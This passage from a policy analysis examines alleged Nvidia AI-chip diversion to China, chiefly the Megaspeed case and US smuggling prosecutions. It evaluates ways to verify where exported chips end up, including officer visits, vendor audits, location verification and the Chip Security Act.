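| Mid-November 2025 | The chips were "where they are supposed to be" | How many chips Nvidia had expected to find |
| December 2025 | Inventory details showed only a few thousand Blackwell chips in the data centres | Where the other Blackwell chips were |
| Mid-December 2025 | After visits to more warehouses, Nvidia had identified "substantially" all of the products | How many chips were in the warehouses |
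| November 2026 | Chief executive Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" | The count itself |

Outside accounts put the gap at about 50,000 chips but describe it differently. According to Grunewald, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and could find only about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports instead that Nvidia's count of the chips *sold* to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 short.

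If Nvidia's sales list was incomplete, its staff could have found every chip on the list and truthfully reported in November that nothing was missing. An inspector working from that list would never have asked about the other 50,000.

The missing chips may also have been the most valuable ones. If "more than half" refers to value, Megaspeed imported at least $2.3 billion of Blackwell hardware. At about $45,000 a chip, the price implied by a later shipment, that is roughly 51,000 chips. The remaining 85,000 would have cost about $27,000 each, a plausible price for older models. These counts are close to the 50,000 chips missing and 86,000 found, and they fit with Nvidia seeing so few Blackwell chips in the data centres.

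The chips may have been in warehouses, as Nvidia says, because Megaspeed had bought them faster than it could install them. But most of the Blackwell chips had arrived more than six months earlier, which is a long time to leave $2 billion of hardware uninstalled. If Nvidia only counted the boxes, it could have missed replicas like those in the Super Micro case, so a better test would be useful.

Bloomberg also contacted the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told the US government it had visited. Two said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on this. Megaspeed might have used a subtenant's name, or the operators might have been mistaken, but operators should normally know whose servers they house.

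Nvidia was also not an independent inspector, because Megaspeed was a major customer.

#### The US check in June 2025

A joint statement from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), issued on 16 November, gives the official account. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after "proactive monitoring" turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.

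The statement gives neither the result of the visit nor its location. The presence of Singaporean police suggests that it was in Singapore, since they have no authority in Malaysia, where most of Megaspeed's operations were. The agents may therefore have seen an office and few, if any, of the chips. The visit could still have helped them establish who ran the company, but they would have needed to go to Malaysia to count the servers.

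Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list that same month. Yet in November 2025 Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, valued at roughly $787 million, according to Malaysian trade records cited by Stanciuc. Nvidia says that Commerce has since let it send Megaspeed parts and replacements, but 17,544 chips is about 13 percent of everything Megaspeed had imported, far too many for repairs. Server makers or resellers may have been filling older orders. Nvidia also told Bloomberg that November that it had asked the US government whether it had to cut Megaspeed off, and that the government had said no. Nvidia would have had little reason to ask if it had already stopped all sales.

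The handover to the Justice Department is also disputed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents in August 2025 to say that Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting. According to a Commerce official, Kessler told them to handle the case strictly by the book. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work. This sequence doesn't prove the emails caused the pause, and prosecutors often take over cases that may lead to criminal charges. The joint statement does not mention the emails.

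#### The contracts and the rack in Shanghai

On 1 December 2026, Reuters published details of internal Megaspeed records covering about $13.3 billion of deals in 2024 and 2025. The total includes contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), so it cannot be compared directly with the $4.6 billion of imports. About $300 million of it comes from agreements between Megaspeed's subsidiaries.

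Many of the largest deals involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore unit. InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026) describes one record of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and another of $1.52 billion for 440. At about $3.5 million each, these systems were probably racks holding 72 chips. Megaspeed also ordered $804 million of GB300 hardware from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (2026).

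The records are good evidence that Chinese demand drove Megaspeed's business, but they do not identify the final users of the computing power or show that any hardware entered China. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

In late November 2026, a GB300 rack reportedly turned up at a Megaspeed-linked site in Shanghai. Its maker, Gigabyte, said it was a licensed sample that had gone to Malaysia in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Gigabyte is Taiwanese, so the licence could have been Taiwanese. Nobody has confirmed how the rack reached China. Even if Megaspeed moved it, it would account for only 72 chips, but it may turn out to be more important than the contracts because its serial numbers could help investigators trace the route.

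#### The positions in December 2026

Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could resolve much of the dispute if the firm reads identifiers from the chips themselves and compares them with the server makers' records. A chip count without serial numbers would add little to what Nvidia has already said. Megaspeed also says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

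Nvidia says it has accounted for the chips. US prosecutors have subpoenaed the company for information in the Megaspeed and Super Micro investigations but are treating it as a witness, according to a Reuters source quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*.

The American criminal investigation is still open, and no charges against Megaspeed had been reported by late November. BIS added the company to the Entity List based on risk. Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke local law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore police had questioned Alice Huang and released her because there was "no basis for further prosecution", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry said in December 2025 that it had no clear evidence of violations.

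If Commerce's account is right, BIS found Megaspeed through its own monitoring and deserves some credit for that. The public learned of the case mainly from journalists. An October 2025 letter to Commerce from Senator Cotton's office (2025), for example, cites a published report on the company. BIS had begun investigating at least nine months before the letter, and Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the meantime.

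### The prosecutions in Texas, Florida and New York

The joint statement cites 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The six investigations probably include the Super Micro and EarthMade cases and the three described here.

#### Operation Gatekeeper

Federal prosecutors in Houston announced Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025. They said Alan Hao Hsu, who ran the Texas company Hao Global, and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his company had pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors also charged two other men. The $160 million includes attempted exports, which may be why Tom's Hardware refers to only tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips reaching China.

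The group allegedly told suppliers that the chips were for customers in the United States or places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers in US warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", and the shipping papers described the goods as ordinary computer parts. A BIS specialist searching export records for Nvidia hardware would have had little chance of finding the shipments.

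No end-use check appears in the public account, and it is unclear what one could have examined. A sale to a Texas company for an American customer is not an export, so BIS had no foreign buyer to visit. The smugglers allegedly arranged their own inspections, with one defendant recruiting people to examine the relabelled chips on behalf of a Hong Kong logistics company.

Authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Prosecutors did not say what first led them to the group.

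#### The Tampa property company

In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The buyer was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never taken part in a property transaction, according to the indictment. The group allegedly exported 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, between October 2024 and January 2025.

Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other of 50 H200s, according to Fortune (2026). Investigators therefore knew about the group while it was still operating, but they have not explained how they found out. Again, no end-use check is known to have taken place.

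This fraud should have been easy to catch at the point of sale. If a supplier had asked why a property company needed supercomputers or where it would install them, the company probably would not have had a convincing answer.

#### The attempted sale to Thailand

The March 2026 indictment over a Thai front company concerns orders that never shipped. The larger order was for 500 servers, or about 4,000 chips if each held eight. The declared user was the Thai company, and the only known check was the supplier's request for an end-user certificate and more information.

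Most of the publicly described evidence is the men's own messages. Investigators may have obtained them after a tip from a suspicious supplier, or while looking into something else. As this case shows, prosecutors can act on an attempted diversion, whereas post-shipment verification is possible only after the goods arrive.

### Singapore's fraud case

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. The transactions were worth about $390 million. The servers came from Dell and Super Micro and were sent from Singapore to Malaysia, but the government did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

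Singapore police acted on an anonymous tip, according to K. Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister. No US end-use check is known to have prompted the case. Shanmugam did not link the case to any Chinese buyer, according to Fortune (2025). One defendant appears to be the chief executive of Aperia, an early official Nvidia cloud partner in the region. He is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty, according to Grunewald.

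The manufacturers may have been looking for similar problems at the time. In December 2024, The Information reported that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to audit customers in South-East Asia and confirm that the customers still had their servers. It is unknown whether one of those audits led to the tip.

Singapore's prosecutors only need to show that the men lied to a supplier. They can do that with purchase documents and witnesses in Singapore, even if nobody finds the servers.

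### Checks that found evidence of diversion

The clearest public example of an officer's visit producing evidence about AI chips is the ALX Solutions case. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people connected with the company, located in El Monte, California, over exports of Nvidia chips. ALX had declared a customer in Singapore for an order invoiced at about $28 million. According to the criminal complaint, a US export control officer there could not confirm that the chips had arrived and found that the customer did not exist at the listed address.

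The officer discovered this without a technical test. The visit took place after the chips had left the United States, and it is not known whether it started the investigation or confirmed an existing suspicion, but it gave prosecutors a specific false statement to include in their complaint.

Outside the AI chip trade, the best-documented recent example is AR Sales, an Indian company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) added to the Entity List in September 2025. The bureau found that the company had diverted or tried to divert US goods to Russia, and that its "dilatory, evasive, or misleading behavior" had prevented end-use checks or made them inaccurate. The listing refers only to "U.S.-origin items", which may or may not have been electronics. It gives the diversion and the obstruction as separate reasons, so it is unclear whether the bureau discovered the diversion through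 a check.

BIS's Russia-related checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 produced 38 unfavorable results, which is broader evidence that visits can find violations. But the inspector general's audit does not describe each case, so readers cannot tell how many of the 38 began with a tip that had already identified the violator.

### Cases by source of discovery

The table lists the earliest source that anyone has made public. All the figures are allegations except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

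| How the case came to light | Case | Volume | Declared user | End-use check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS monitoring, then journalists | Megaspeed | About 50,000 of 136,000 chips in dispute | Megaspeed | June 2025; result not published |
| Anonymous tip to local police | Singapore fraud case | $390 million of servers | False, according to prosecutors | None known |
| Not disclosed | ALX Solutions | One order of about $28 million, among others | A company in Singapore | Officer could not find the company |
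| Not disclosed, though the manufacturer's compliance team had raised doubts | Super Micro | At least $510 million of servers, out of $2.5 billion sold | "Company-1" in South-East Asia | December 2025; result not published |
| Not disclosed | EarthMade | More than $300 million of servers | Buyers that needed no licence | None known |
| Not disclosed | Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of chips, including attempts | Customers in the US, Taiwan, Thailand and elsewhere | None known |
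| Not disclosed | Tampa | 400 chips exported, two shipments stopped | Janford Realtor | None known |
| Not disclosed | Thailand | 500 servers, never shipped | A Thai company | None known |
| Not disclosed | AR Sales (not known to involve AI chips) | Not stated | Not stated | Company prevented or distorted checks |

The most common entry is "Not disclosed", so the table cannot be used to rank the methods. Prosecutors have good reason to protect an informant or an intelligence source, and an end-use check could have prompted any of these cases. Several cases include payment evidence, but no public account identifies a bank report as the starting point.

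Successful checks are especially likely to be missing from the public cases. If an officer reports an empty office and BIS refuses the next licence, there is no indictment and the public does not hear about it. A buyer that decides against reselling its servers because an officer might visit leaves no record. Checks that an operator defeated are missing too, because BIS will have rated them favorable.

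The table also over-represents cases that outsiders can investigate. Journalists could compare Megaspeed's imports with its data centres partly because Malaysian and Indonesian customs records are available. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, similarly combined Chinese government documents with trade and corporate data to study diversion routes. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing filings show the AI company Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. Buyers that use cash, private companies and false customs descriptions will rarely appear in such research.

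In the ALX, EarthMade, Gatekeeper and Tampa cases, an American company obtained the hardware before it went abroad, a pattern that this bias probably doesn't fully explain. A BIS agent based in the United States could have visited all four companies without asking another government for permission.

### How much the known cases leave out

The American prosecutions cover only part of the alleged trade. At $280,000 per eight-chip server, the EarthMade and Gatekeeper totals come to about 13,000 chips. Even if every server that Company-1 bought from Super Micro went to China, that case would add between 40,000 and 71,000 more chips.

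The research group Epoch AI has compiled a database of allegations from 2024 and 2025, including press reports, that chips were diverted or went missing. These chips add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, a measure that counts a more powerful chip as several H100s. That is about a quarter of the computing power that China is estimated to have imported legally or produced itself. Epoch AI then adjusts the total for false or exaggerated allegations and for unreported cases. The adjusted estimate overlaps substantially with a separate one that Epoch AI bases on the number of vendors in the resale market and the size of their deals.

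A few disputed cases could greatly change the total. If the database includes the 50,000 Megaspeed chips and most of them are Blackwells, each worth more than two H100s, they would account for over a third of the 300,000. Nvidia says it has found those chips. Another claim could raise the total. Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. Grunewald, who relays the claim, cautions that it is unclear how far these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

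Other analysts put the figure at up to 1.5 million chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. Estimates this far apart are a poor guide to the true amount, but even 300,000 chips is several times what US prosecutors have alleged in court. BIS therefore cannot judge how well its checks work by the cases that end in an indictment.

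## Ways to strengthen or replace the officer's visit

An officer's visit can fail in several ways, and no single remedy deals with all of them. BIS may never make the visit, the host government may refuse it, the operator may show the officer false hardware, or the servers may be moved after the officer leaves.

| Remedy | What it adds | Main cost | Who must agree | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
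| More visits by US officers | More sites seen | Officers and travel | Congress, the host government and the operator | The host refuses, or officers visit the wrong sites |
| Access agreed before the sale | A right to enter and return | Slower sales | The host government and the buyer | The host stops cooperating once it has the chips |
| Audits by chip and server makers | Serial numbers and technical skill | Staff paid by the maker | The maker and its customer | The maker wants the next sale |
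| Checks by allied governments | Power to search premises | Shared intelligence | The ally | The diverter has broken no local law |
| Location verification | Frequent evidence of roughly where a running chip is | Software and nearby servers | The chip maker and the operator | The chip is offline, or someone has stolen its key |
| Cameras and seals | A record of movement between visits | Equipment, and people to review it | The operator and probably the host | Staff remove chips out of view |
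| Inspections after an alert | Visits where the evidence points | Fast travel and some false alarms | The host government | The officer arrives too late |

### A visit for every computer

Congress once tried requiring a visit for every machine. In 1996 the Clinton administration let exporters sell most high-performance computers to civilian buyers without a licence. The next year, exporters sent several of these computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. Congress responded with a provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998 that required the Commerce Department to verify every computer above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second that went to any of 50 countries of concern. Exporters also had to give notice of many of these sales, and government agencies had ten days to object.

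GAO reviewed the law in September 1999. The table shows the first year, which ended on 17 November 1998.

| Destination | Computers exported | Computers verified | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 14 other countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

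China accounted for two-thirds of the missing visits. Congress had ordered the visits, but they required China's consent, and its government would not allow checks on the 105 computers shipped before June 1998, when the two countries reached an arrangement on visits. Another 82 computers were shipped later but lacked the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement required. American rules did not make exporters obtain one until February 1999.

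Commerce rated all 104 completed checks favorable, but one unfinished check found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military end user.

The advance notices stopped many more sales. Between February 1998 and March 1999, agencies reviewed 938 notices and required licence applications for 101. They approved 16 applications, denied six and returned 79 without a decision, which also blocked the export. Some of the 85 blocked sales may have been harmless, and some exporters switched to slower computers that needed no licence. Still, the agencies could act on a notice before the computer left the United States.

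#### Why the rule did not last

William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, said the visits were "good intentions leading to wasteful government expense and no improvement to national security". In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Report* (1999), he complained of repeated visits to banks, insurers and telephone companies. Commerce also told GAO that the visits would soon become impossible as computers got faster and cheaper. GAO was not persuaded, because the department had no analysis behind the prediction and could not name any other check it had dropped to make the visits.

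The workload did outgrow the department, which had a backlog of about 700 inspections by January 2002, although some were for computers no longer advanced enough to control, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). A Commerce official testified that China was still refusing access to advanced computers with potential military uses. By then, Congress had let the speed threshold for visits rise along with the threshold for advance notices. The visit requirement was still in the US Code in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Post-shipment Verification of Export of High Performance Computers*.

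A similar law for AI chips would work better if it required visits per site instead of per machine. It could require a yearly visit to every foreign site with more than 95 eight-chip servers, and exempt sites whose chips had become obsolete. If each visit took a week, including travel and paperwork, one officer could cover about 46 sites a year, and ten officers about 460. That workload is manageable, but the law would not help if a government refused entry.

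#### What GAO concluded in 2004

More visits also achieve little if BIS does not use what officers find. In its 2004 report, GAO concluded that post-shipment verification gave only "limited assurance" that buyers were using goods properly. The 428 checks it reviewed covered about 6 percent of the 7,680 licences Commerce had approved for countries of concern. Commerce officials said the results mattered less in licensing decisions than tips from industry or information from other agencies. One official called an unfavorable check the opinion of two individuals. Officials also said that no closed enforcement case had begun with a verification, though the department could not use its database to trace where cases came from.

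GAO recommended better technical training, checks on compliance with licence conditions, and a rule requiring exporters to give end users those conditions in writing. Commerce generally agreed but said GAO had underestimated how useful the visits were for later licensing. GAO accepted that the possibility of a visit might deter some buyers. All three recommendations would cost much less than a new overseas post and make each visit more useful.

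### Access agreed before the chips leave

In October 2024, BIS tried offering data centres easier exports in exchange for access to their sites. It opened its validated end-user programme to them, so that an approved operator could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each export.

In return, the operator accepted much closer supervision than an ordinary buyer, as set out in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*:

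- Before approval, four US departments assessed its customers, its security and its willingness to admit US inspectors.
- Its government had to give the United States assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology.
- Every six months it had to report its inventory, its customers and how they were using the computing power.
- It could move the chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites.

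The programme excluded China and the other arms-embargoed countries. The requirement for government assurances addressed a weakness in the older version of the scheme, which did cover Chinese companies. Those companies agreed to on-site reviews, but Commerce had no agreement with China allowing US officials to conduct them, according to a GAO finding reported by eWeek.

The half-yearly inventory could be as useful as the right to enter. An operator that has sold 200 servers must either report the loss or submit a false count in writing, which an officer can check at the next visit. However, the programme suits large, stable operators. A front company would never apply, so the scheme reduces the number of sites BIS has to worry about but does not find the worst ones.

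#### The Gulf deals

The chip sales to the Gulf involve a similar bargain at a larger scale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for G42 and the same number for Humain, a state-backed Saudi company. It is not public whether the security and reporting requirements give US officers a right to enter at short notice. Such a right would matter more than the general promise of security.

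The prospect of further approvals gives the United States leverage over both buyers. But an administration that has presented a deal as a diplomatic success may be reluctant to halt it over an officer's three-week wait for an appointment.

#### Conditions in ordinary licences

BIS can write similar terms into individual licences, and since November 2026 exports to most buyers in the five countries it considers risky have needed a licence. A condition could require the operator to admit officers at two days' notice for as long as it holds the chips, and to keep a list of serial numbers.

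BIS could also release an order in stages. If a new operator wants 1,000 servers, BIS could license 100 first and the other 900 only after an officer has seen the first batch running. This would limit what a dishonest buyer could divert before the first visit to 100 servers, but it would also make honest buyers wait for the rest of their order.

BIS could also give easier export terms to chips that are harder to divert. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (Burga, 2025) proposed this for a licence exception that let companies in many countries import up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year. The limit would have fallen to 200 in places with a high risk of diversion unless the chips had approved security features, such as location verification. BIS has since rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which those limits depended on, but it could apply the same idea by processing applications faster for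 buyers that accept location checks.

### Audits by the companies that make the hardware

Chip designers and server makers have several advantages over BIS. They know the serial numbers, they employ people who can open a server, and they can withhold spare parts or future deliveries. Their staff visit as suppliers rather than foreign law-enforcement agents, so they usually need only the customer's permission.

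But they have a serious conflict of interest, because an auditor who finds a diversion may lose the company one of its best customers. Staff at Super Micro allegedly chose a "friendly" auditor for their own company's inspection, and Megaspeed was a major buyer from Nvidia when Nvidia checked it and vouched for it.

In December 2026, Congress examined Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with Megaspeed's Alice Huang, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. He had resigned over the matter on 12 November and returned eleven days later with the board's unanimous approval. He says he believes Nvidia complied with the export laws and that he gave her no confidential information.

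In a House interview, Jensen Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what vetting it had done, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Lawmakers asked Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government about Megaspeed as a favour to her. Teter answered that one "must consider the possibility", according to the committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority selected what to include in both documents, and neither shows that Nvidia's inspectors miscounted anything. But when the head of a company has a personal tie to a customer, outsiders cannot rely on the company's word that it inspected that customer properly.

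Nvidia has since created a compliance post that reports to both the chief executive and the board, and will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026). Reporting to the board is an improvement. A stronger reform would be to give BIS the serial numbers, photographs and test results from every inspection, so that an officer could repeat part of the inspection.

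#### Independent auditors

BIS could also accredit outside auditors, as Avellar suggests. No such system exists yet. Exporters would pay the fees, so the number of inspections could grow without a larger BIS budget. But if exporters also chose the auditors, auditors might compete for their business by being lenient. BIS could prevent much of that by assigning an auditor to each site at random and sending its own officers to recheck perhaps one site in twenty.

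Auditors could do part of the inspection by video, directing an employee with a camera to particular racks. This is much cheaper than flying to the site, but an operator can more easily stage the scene or even generate the video with AI. A warehouse of dummy servers would probably look as convincing on a screen as it did in person.

### Checks by allied governments

Police and prosecutors in the host country have search powers that an American officer lacks, as the cases in Singapore and Taiwan show. The main drawbacks of relying on them are that the United States must share its intelligence and give up some control over the timing.

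A weakness of joint checks is that foreign police enforce their own countries' laws. A company that resells servers against US rules may have committed no offence in Singapore or Malaysia unless it lied to a supplier or to customs. Allied governments may also be lenient with a data centre that employs their citizens. Joint checks would work best where the buyer must sign a local declaration of who will use the chips, because a false declaration would give the police a reason to act.

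### Evidence from the chip itself

Location verification could show where a chip is without anyone visiting it. A server at a known place, called a landmark, asks the chip for a signed reply, as an officer can do on site, and measures how long the reply takes. A signal takes time to travel, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby. If v is the signal's speed and t is the time for the round trip, the chip is no farther away than

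d = v × t / 2

In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 × 6 / 2 = 600 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even a radio link at the full speed of light would only raise the limit to 900 kilometres.

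An operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but not closer. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the network may just be busy. Each millisecond of uncertainty about how long the chip takes to sign its reply adds about 100 kilometres to the limit on its distance. Using several landmarks around the chip can narrow the area where it could be.

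The method is too coarse to replace a visit. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* quotes a former engineer, Tim Fist, as saying that it would locate chips to the country level. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, estimates that the best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not whether it is in the declared data centre or a warehouse across town. The method also cannot identify customers who use the chips remotely.

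#### Chips that do not answer

A smuggler's easiest response is to disconnect the chip. Burga argues that this would raise an alarm, because a chip that stops replying no longer confirms that it is in an approved place. Spoofing would be harder, because someone would have to extract the secret key from every chip in the shipment and use those keys to reply from Malaysia.

Chips also send no signal while they are in a ship or a warehouse, as Avellar notes. In the Super Micro case, the real servers allegedly went on to China soon after delivery, so they might never have sent a signal from the declared address. Location checks would have helped only if someone had noticed that the signals were missing. A rule could require every chip to report from its approved country by a deadline, such as 60 days after delivery. If BIS had applied that rule to the spring 2025 shipments, it would have had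 a warning by midsummer, several months before its officer reached the warehouse.

#### Cameras and seals

Between visits, a sealed camera could record the doors that servers have to pass through to leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used such cameras to monitor nuclear material. The camera digitally signs each image so that nobody can alter it undetected, and the housing shows evidence of any attempt to open it. Numbered seals on the server cases would make it harder to remove the chips and leave the empty cases in place.

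A few cameras would cost far less than a single AI server. The main obstacle is consent, since an operator may not want a foreign government to have pictures of its staff and equipment. The operator could keep the recordings on site and let an officer review them during a visit. It would also need to explain power cuts and blocked views quickly, because a smuggler could fake a fault to hide the removal of chips.

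#### Inspections after an alert

Technical evidence is probably most useful for choosing which sites to visit. Avellar proposes starting with delay measurements, then doing a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

Suppose again that ten of 200 buyers have diverted their servers, and that an alert system flags eight of them along with 19 of the 190 honest buyers. Officers would make 27 visits to find eight diverters. The same number of random visits would find only one or two. The system would still miss two diverters, so BIS should keep some visits random.

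The officer must also arrive before the operator can explain the alert away or find replacement chips. If the host government is slow to approve the visit, BIS could withhold the operator's next licence until the chips respond or an officer sees them.

### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require exported AI chips to have a means of detecting diversion. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the first draft avoided mandatory kill switches, which could shut a chip down remotely. Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who cosponsors the act, had earlier told Reuters that he also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

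Under the version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, Commerce would have a year from enactment to impose the requirement. It could choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and periodic on-site audits (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026) and company attestations (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). If Commerce chose attestations alone, the act would add almost nothing, because a smuggler who has already signed a false end-user statement would sign a false attestation too.

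Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An operator that knows the schedule can bring servers back for the audit. This is a good objection, and Commerce could address it in its own rules without any change to the bill.

#### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also complains that trade associations want proof at global scale before the law can take effect, while opposing the law that would lead to deployment at that scale.

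Nvidia's main public objection is about security. In 2025 it argued that kill switches and back doors would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit and damage trust in American technology. This argument is strong against a remote off switch but weaker against a signed reply, which need not let anyone control the chip or read the customer's data. Location software could still have bugs, so outside experts should test it before operators are required to run it.

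Some critics worry more about sales. In the column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) argues for leaving the chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the industry. Foreign buyers may prefer chips that do not report to an American company, but many already need a US licence, and some would probably accept location checks to get it faster.

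#### Where matters stand in December 2026

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to put three export-control measures aimed at China into the annual defence bill. In mid-November the Chip Security Act was still under negotiation as part of that bill, with a final text due in December. If Congress passes the Act in December with the one-year deadline intact, Commerce would have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

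On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software combines readings from the servers with communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). BIS can use the results in its audits.

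The announcement makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, at least in software. Coverage is still modest, since Fleet Intelligence runs on more than 100,000 chips, while Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Nvidia has also given no start date for the requirement. A buyer that claims to want servers for its own use, as the customer in the Super Micro case allegedly did, might not count as a neocloud. Nvidia also runs the system, so BIS would need the raw measurements to check its conclusions.

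### Which combinations answer which failure

BIS makes too few visits, but it could use location checks and half-yearly inventories to clear most large operators remotely, and reserve its officers for alerts, new buyers and a random sample. Accredited auditors could do routine counts. Hiring more officers would also help, but experience with the 1990s law suggests that requiring them to visit every site would send many of them to low-risk buyers such as banks.

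More officers and better tests don't help if the host refuses access. The best answer is to agree on access before the sale, release the order in stages and withhold the next licence if the host stalls. Location signals would give BIS some evidence in the meantime. These measures are weakest in mainland China, where the government controls the visits and could also tell operators to switch off the signals.

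A signed reply from each chip, collected with the network disconnected and checked against the maker's records, would expose dummy servers. If a buyer has thousands of servers still in boxes, the simplest and most useful rule would be to require it to install and run them before ordering more.

Technical evidence has the clearest advantage in detecting movement after the visit, since an officer cannot stay in the building. Regular location checks could show that a running chip has not gone to China, while seals and cameras could reveal moves too short for those checks to detect. When a chip stops responding, someone still has to find out whether it has failed or left the country, and that may take another visit.
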